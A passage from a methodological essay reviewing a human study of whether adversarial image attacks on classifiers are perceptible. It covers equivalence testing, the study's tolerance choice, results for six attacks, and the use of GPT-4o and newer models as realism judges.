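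One experiment gives a rough idea of how much the comprehension test matters. Fazlija and colleagues let seven people who had found only four of the six edited photographs rate images from cAdv, the colour attack by Bhattad and colleagues. The main results exclude these seven, but an appendix gives the averages with them included, so we can work out the seven's average ratings. These were about −1.44 for the altured images and 0.64 for the real ones, compared with −1.67 and 0.92 for the people who had passed. The seven did worse but still noticed most of the changes. This comparison can't show how much the explanation helped, because everyone had read it.

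Warning people that some images are altered is not enough to make them good at finding slight changes. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants knew this and labeled each image "perturbed" or "clean". They identified only 42% of the altered images when the limit on pixel changes was 16, and 27.4% when it was 8. If warned viewers identify nearly all of an attack's images as altered, the changes are probably large.

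Age may also have helped SCOOTER's participants, whose median age was 29. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that people in their 20s correctly classified portraits as real or generated 88.5% of the time, compared with 65.9% for people in their 60s. SCOOTER's participants were probably somewhat better than the general public at detecting altered images, although recognising a generated face is a different task from noticing a recoloured photograph. SCOOTER's results are best read as a measure of what alert viewers can notice when they know that some images are altered.

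### Testing whether two averages are close enough

An ordinary significance test assumes that two groups have the same average. A small p-value is evidence against that assumption, but a large one is not evidence for it. A study with very few participants will usually find "no significant difference" even if the attack is easy to see, so if that result counted as success, researchers would benefit from collecting less data.

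An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the averages differ by more than a tolerance fixed in advance, and researchers need enough evidence to reject it. Let d be the average rating of the real images minus that of the altered ones, and s the standard error of d, which measures how much d would vary by chance. With a tolerance of 0.2, the procedure has four steps.

1. Calculate t₁ = (0.2 − d)/s. A large value is evidence that real images do not score more than 0.2 points above altered ones.
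2. Calculate t₂ = (0.2 + d)/s. A large value is evidence that altered images do not score more than 0.2 points above real ones.
3. Convert each value to a p-value. In a large study, p is below 0.05 when t is above about 1.65.
4. Call the averages equivalent only if both p-values are below 0.05.

This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for d to lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. The table applies this rule to three imaginary studies.

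| Gap (d) | Standard error (s) | p-value, ordinary test | 90% interval | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.23 | −0.11 to 0.71 | No |
| 0.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 | −0.25 to 0.25 | No |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 to 0.17 | Yes |

In the top row, the ordinary test finds no significant difference, although the true gap could be 0.7 points. In the middle row, the averages are identical, but the study is too small to rule out a gap above 0.2. In the bottom row, the attack's images score significantly lower than real ones, but the attack passes because the difference is reliably small.

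Some participants are more suspicious than others, and some photographs look stranger than others, so 50 ratings from one person can't be treated as independent when calculating the standard error. SCOOTER's scripts therefore use a mixed-effects model, which accounts for both kinds of variation.

### Where the 0.2 tolerance comes from

Fazlija and colleagues based the tolerance on how much the ratings of real photographs vary between groups of participants. For each of the first three experiments, they drew 50 million random subsets of 50 participants and calculated the average real-image rating in each subset. In the first experiment, the overall average was 0.921 and the subset averages ranged from 0.748 to 1.114. The largest deviation was 0.193, which they apparently rounded up to 0.2.

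This measures sampling noise and doesn't show that a gap of 0.2 is too small to matter. Real photographs scored about 0.9 on average, so an attack could stay within the tolerance even if everyone rated about 7% of its images "definitely modified", as long as the rest looked as real as the originals.

The simulations also underestimate the noise, because the subsets of 50 were drawn from pools of only 61 or 74 people and so overlapped heavily. Within each experiment, the subset averages had a standard deviation of about 0.03, but the averages of separate groups of 50 would have a standard deviation of about 0.06.

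The other images in a study also seem to affect how real an ordinary photograph looks. Real photographs had an average rating of about 1.0 in some experiments but 0.59 in another, a difference far larger than the tolerance. The altered images in that experiment were the hardest to spot, which presumably made participants suspicious of the real ones too. An attack's rating is therefore meaningful only when compared with the ratings of real images in the same experiment.

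### Six attacks, none of them imperceptible

Across the six experiments, 346 participants gave 17,300 ratings of altered images and the same number of ratings of real ones. The hue-and-saturation attack, cAdv and Natural Color Fool change a photograph's colours, while DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion models to redraw it. The table shows how often each attack fooled the classifier and how participants rated the images that fooled it.

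| Attack | Fooled the classifier (%) | Altered images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue-and-saturation attack | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Even AdvPP's gap is more than five times the tolerance, so the doubts about where to set it don't change the verdict. Newer attacks were not reliably harder to notice. The 2018 hue-and-saturation attack had a smaller gap than every later attack except AdvPP and ACA.

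Fazlija and colleagues are right that people can see the changes, but they describe the failed equivalence tests as significant evidence of this. By their own reasoning, a failed test is not enough, since a small study can fail for lack of data. The reversed test does support their conclusion. The p-value for the assumption that real images score more than 0.2 points higher was 1.000 for every attack. If we instead assume that the gap is at most 0.2, the p-value is one minus that figure, or practically zero.

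In a seventh experiment, 50 participants rated images from a variant of the method that won the 2021 ImageNet competition. These images averaged −0.52, compared with 0.49 for real photographs, a gap of 1.01. The two published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.21, so the 90% interval extends about 0.35 points on either side of the gap. With that much uncertainty, the attack would have failed even if the gap had been zero. Only 108 altered images were available, which probably added to the uncertainty, so 50 participants may not always be enough for an attack to pass.

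The figures from Fazlija and colleagues suggest that attacks that fool the classifier more often are also easier to notice, although the researchers conclude that the two are unrelated. Ranking all seven attacks by success rate and by gap gives a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 would mean identical orders). Natural Color Fool was the most successful attack and the easiest to notice, while the 2021 method fooled the classifier on only 3.6% of photographs and had the smallest gap. However, seven attacks are few, and an attack that rarely succeeds may succeed mainly on photographs that need only a slight change. A fairer comparison would use photographs on which every attack succeeded.

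### Why cAdv did so much worse than before

In Bhattad and colleagues' original study, workers chose cAdv's images over unaltered ones 47.6% of the time. SCOOTER's participants gave cAdv's images an average rating of −1.67, so at most 11% of the ratings were "probably real" or "definitely real".

The earlier workers had three seconds to look at a pair of images and then chose the more realistic one. There is no sign that they were trained to spot edits. SCOOTER's participants had training and more time, but they had no unaltered version to compare against, which should have made the task harder.

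The target models also differed. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255, so an attack had to make larger changes to succeed. They also started from the photographs that this classifier had identified correctly with the most confidence, which probably required even larger changes. They report that cAdv added distinctive patches of colour that were less pronounced in the original paper's examples. They suggest the tougher classifier and a strategic choice of examples by the attack's designers as reasons for the difference.

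The protocol is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If people can spot a recoloured image on its own in about six seconds, most should also spot it in three seconds beside an unaltered one. Careless clicking could have hidden this in the earlier study only if more than nine in ten answers were random. So the earlier images were probably much subtler, and the 47.6% may well have been a fair result for attacks on an easier target.

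DiffAttack's success rates suggest that SCOOTER's robust ResNet-50 was much harder to fool than a standard one. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) ran the attack against a standard ResNet-50 and fooled it on 92.7% of 1,000 images. In SCOOTER, the same attack fooled the robust version on only 45.2% of photographs. The two studies also used different photographs, which may explain part of the gap. Success rates don't measure how visible the changes were.

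Fazlija and colleagues offer indirect evidence that their results do not depend on their choice of classifier. They tested the altered images on four standard classifiers and found almost no relationship between how many an image fooled and how real it looked. This doesn't settle the question, because they had made all the images to fool the robust classifier. A direct test would be to run cAdv on the same photographs against a standard and a robust classifier, then put both sets of images through both protocols.

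### No question about class

Fazlija and colleagues' definition requires that people still give the altered image its original label, but neither their main results nor their appendices include a vote on class. The study therefore tests only one of its three conditions, imperceptibility. It does not fully test attack success, because that depends on the label most people give the altered image, which the researchers had to assume was still the original one.

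That assumption is doubtful for ACA. Fazlija and colleagues describe its outputs as entirely new images that "only vaguely resemble their original input image", usually with the main object drawn in an abstract way. ACA's gap of 1.87 is one of the smaller ones, but that could mean only that its images are fairly convincing, even though they differ from the originals.

Whether these images still show the original object also affects how we interpret ACA's success against other classifiers. ACA's images lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 98.9% to 26.6%, although the attack had not targeted that classifier. Of the images that participants rated, more than half fooled all four standard classifiers. ACA may exploit a weakness that many classifiers share, or many of its images may no longer show the original object, in which case the classifiers were right not to give the original label.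 If 30% of the images that fooled the target classifier no longer showed the original object, ACA's success rate would fall from 42.8% to 30.0%.

A class vote on this scale is practical. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026), three annotators labeled each of 5,400 attacked images by choosing from four options in random order: the intended class, the attack's target class and two others. They chose the intended class more than 99.7% of the time. SCOOTER would need separate participants for such a vote, because people who had just searched an image for edits might answer differently.

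### GPT-4o and automatic metrics as substitutes

Fazlija and colleagues also gave GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, a version of the participants' instructions and had it rate every image on the same scale. Rating 2,966 images this way would cost about $4.90. In the table, "flagged" means GPT-4o gave the image a negative rating, and each gap is the difference between the average ratings for real and altered images.

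| Attack | Flagged by GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4o's gap | People's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue-and-saturation attack | 89.1 | 2.71 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 90.2 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 94.7 | 3.31 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 88.7 | 3.32 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 29.5 | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 61.4 | 2.44 | 1.87 |

Fazlija and colleagues recommend GPT-4o only as a first check because it missed so many images from AdvPP and ACA. However, its low detection rate for AdvPP depends on the rating below which an image counts as altered. GPT-4o gave those images an average of 0.50, which is on the "real" side of the scale, but it gave actual photographs 1.81. That gap of 1.31 is larger than the gap in people's ratings. Judged by the gap, all six attacks would have failed with GPT-4o as the rater, as they did with people, and GPT-4o ranked them in almost the same order. It was much less reliable at deciding whether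 a particular image was altered.

Automatic metrics did worse. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight measures of image quality and similarity to the real photographs into one ranking. Natural Color Fool came first, even though people found its changes easiest to see. The researchers also compared 15 metrics with people's average ratings of individual images. The most consistent was TOPIQ, one of the eight measures, which scores an altered image against its original. The table shows how closely TOPIQ's scores tracked people's ratings and the average number of ratings per altered image.

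| Attack | Rank correlation with TOPIQ | Ratings per altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Hue-and-saturation attack | 0.46 | 8.8 |
| cAdv | −0.06 | 3.4 |
| Natural Color Fool | 0.13 | 1.7 |
| DiffAttack | 0.27 | 2.2 |
| AdvPP | 0.10 | 10.4 |
| ACA | 0.14 | 2.3 |

Some of these correlations may be low because the human ratings are noisy. Each image got only two ratings on average, so even a perfect metric could not match the ratings closely. The originally planned minimum of ten would have made this a better test. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because AdvPP's images had the most ratings and TOPIQ still did badly on them.

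### Newer models as judges

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o. Kim and colleagues had 19 of them judge whether 198 portraits were real or AI-generated, under nearly the same conditions as in an earlier study of 1,667 adults. The best, gpt-5.6-sol, scored 92.8%, better than adults in their 20s. But the models varied widely in how often they called portraits fake. People were about equally accurate on real and generated portraits, whereas claude-opus-4.8 called 68% of the real photographs fake and llama-4-maverick called nearly everything real. When the researchers repeated the test with different labeled examples in the prompt, about a quarter of the answers changed at least once over six runs, although some of those changes were ordinary variation between runs.

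*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) found the opposite bias in four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The study used photographs like those people submit in disputes, such as pictures of dented cars and spoiled food, along with AI-generated versions. The models never called a real photograph fake, but they detected an average of only 5.9% of the images from the hardest generator. People detected 48.5% of the same images and called 35.8% of the real photographs fake, so they could tell the difference to some extent, although the paper describes this detection rate as no better than chance.

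Whether a model labels a single image real or fake therefore depends heavily on its threshold. Comparisons between groups of images may be more reliable. In *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026), people and models used a five-point scale to rate how credible generated misinformation looked. Their scores differed slightly, but both rated the same categories as more credible. Researchers who use a model as a judge should also give it real images and report the difference between its scores for real and fake images, as SCOOTER does for people.

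Agreement with human judgments also depends on the model and prompt. In *VETO* (2026), five people judged whether 300 AI edits had succeeded. Gemini agreed with the majority on 87.0% of the edits, and Qwen on 71.9% of those it could be scored on. Splitting the prompt into separate questions raised Gemini's agreement to 88.7% but lowered Qwen's to 56.5%. Using several models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) reports only moderate agreement among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini (kappas from 0.37 to 0.69) on whether altered images looked realistic.

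Adversarial images carry an added risk of misleading the judge, because they were designed to mislead a vision model and the judge is one too. The tests on portraits and evidence photographs did not cover this risk, so good results there may not carry over to adversarial images.

### Crowd data quality

Fazlija and colleagues chose Prolific over Mechanical Turk and similar services because researchers can filter participants without revealing their criteria, which gives people less reason to lie to qualify. They also cite a 2023 comparison by Douglas, Ewell and Brauer as evidence that Prolific's data are better. Even so, 17 of the first 128 people failed the colour test after telling Prolific that they were not colour-blind. Many had never chosen "I don't see a digit", so some were probably inattentive rather than colour-blind.

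The difference between the platforms could matter for older results, since most of them came from Mechanical Turk. None of the studies described here ran the same adversarial images on both platforms, so we can't say how much the choice of platform changed the scores. As in the paired tests, random answers would make an attack look better, here by bringing the gap closer to zero. But 82% of the answers would have to be random for AdvPP's gap to shrink to the 0.2 tolerance. Careless answers are a more serious concern for an attack that only just passes.

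Speed is a poor sign of carelessness. SCOOTER's faster participants tended to do better than slower ones. Tan and colleagues found that the fastest fifth of answers were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the slowest fifth. People probably answer quickly when a fake is obvious. Fazlija and colleagues suggest excluding only participants who average 2.5 seconds or less per image. They also tried combinations of stricter filters on the three colour experiments, but these changed the average ratings by at most about 0.04 points.

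Participants could also let a language model answer for them. SCOOTER's attention checks would probably not catch this, because a model that can read text in images can follow a written instruction and recognise a badly damaged photograph. Copying 106 images into a chatbot by hand would take much longer than six seconds per image, but browser automation software could do it automatically.

The ratings are some evidence that participants did not commonly submit a model's ratings as their own in 2025. GPT-4o gave real photographs an average of 1.81 and AdvPP's images 0.50, while participants in that experiment gave them 0.59 and −0.52. If a fifth of the participants had submitted GPT-4o's ratings, both averages would have risen by more than 0.2 points, but the gap between them would have grown by only 0.04. The verdict on AdvPP would have been the same, and researchers could not have detected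 the substitution from the gap alone. They could detect it by including images on which people and current models are known to disagree, and updating those images as the models change.
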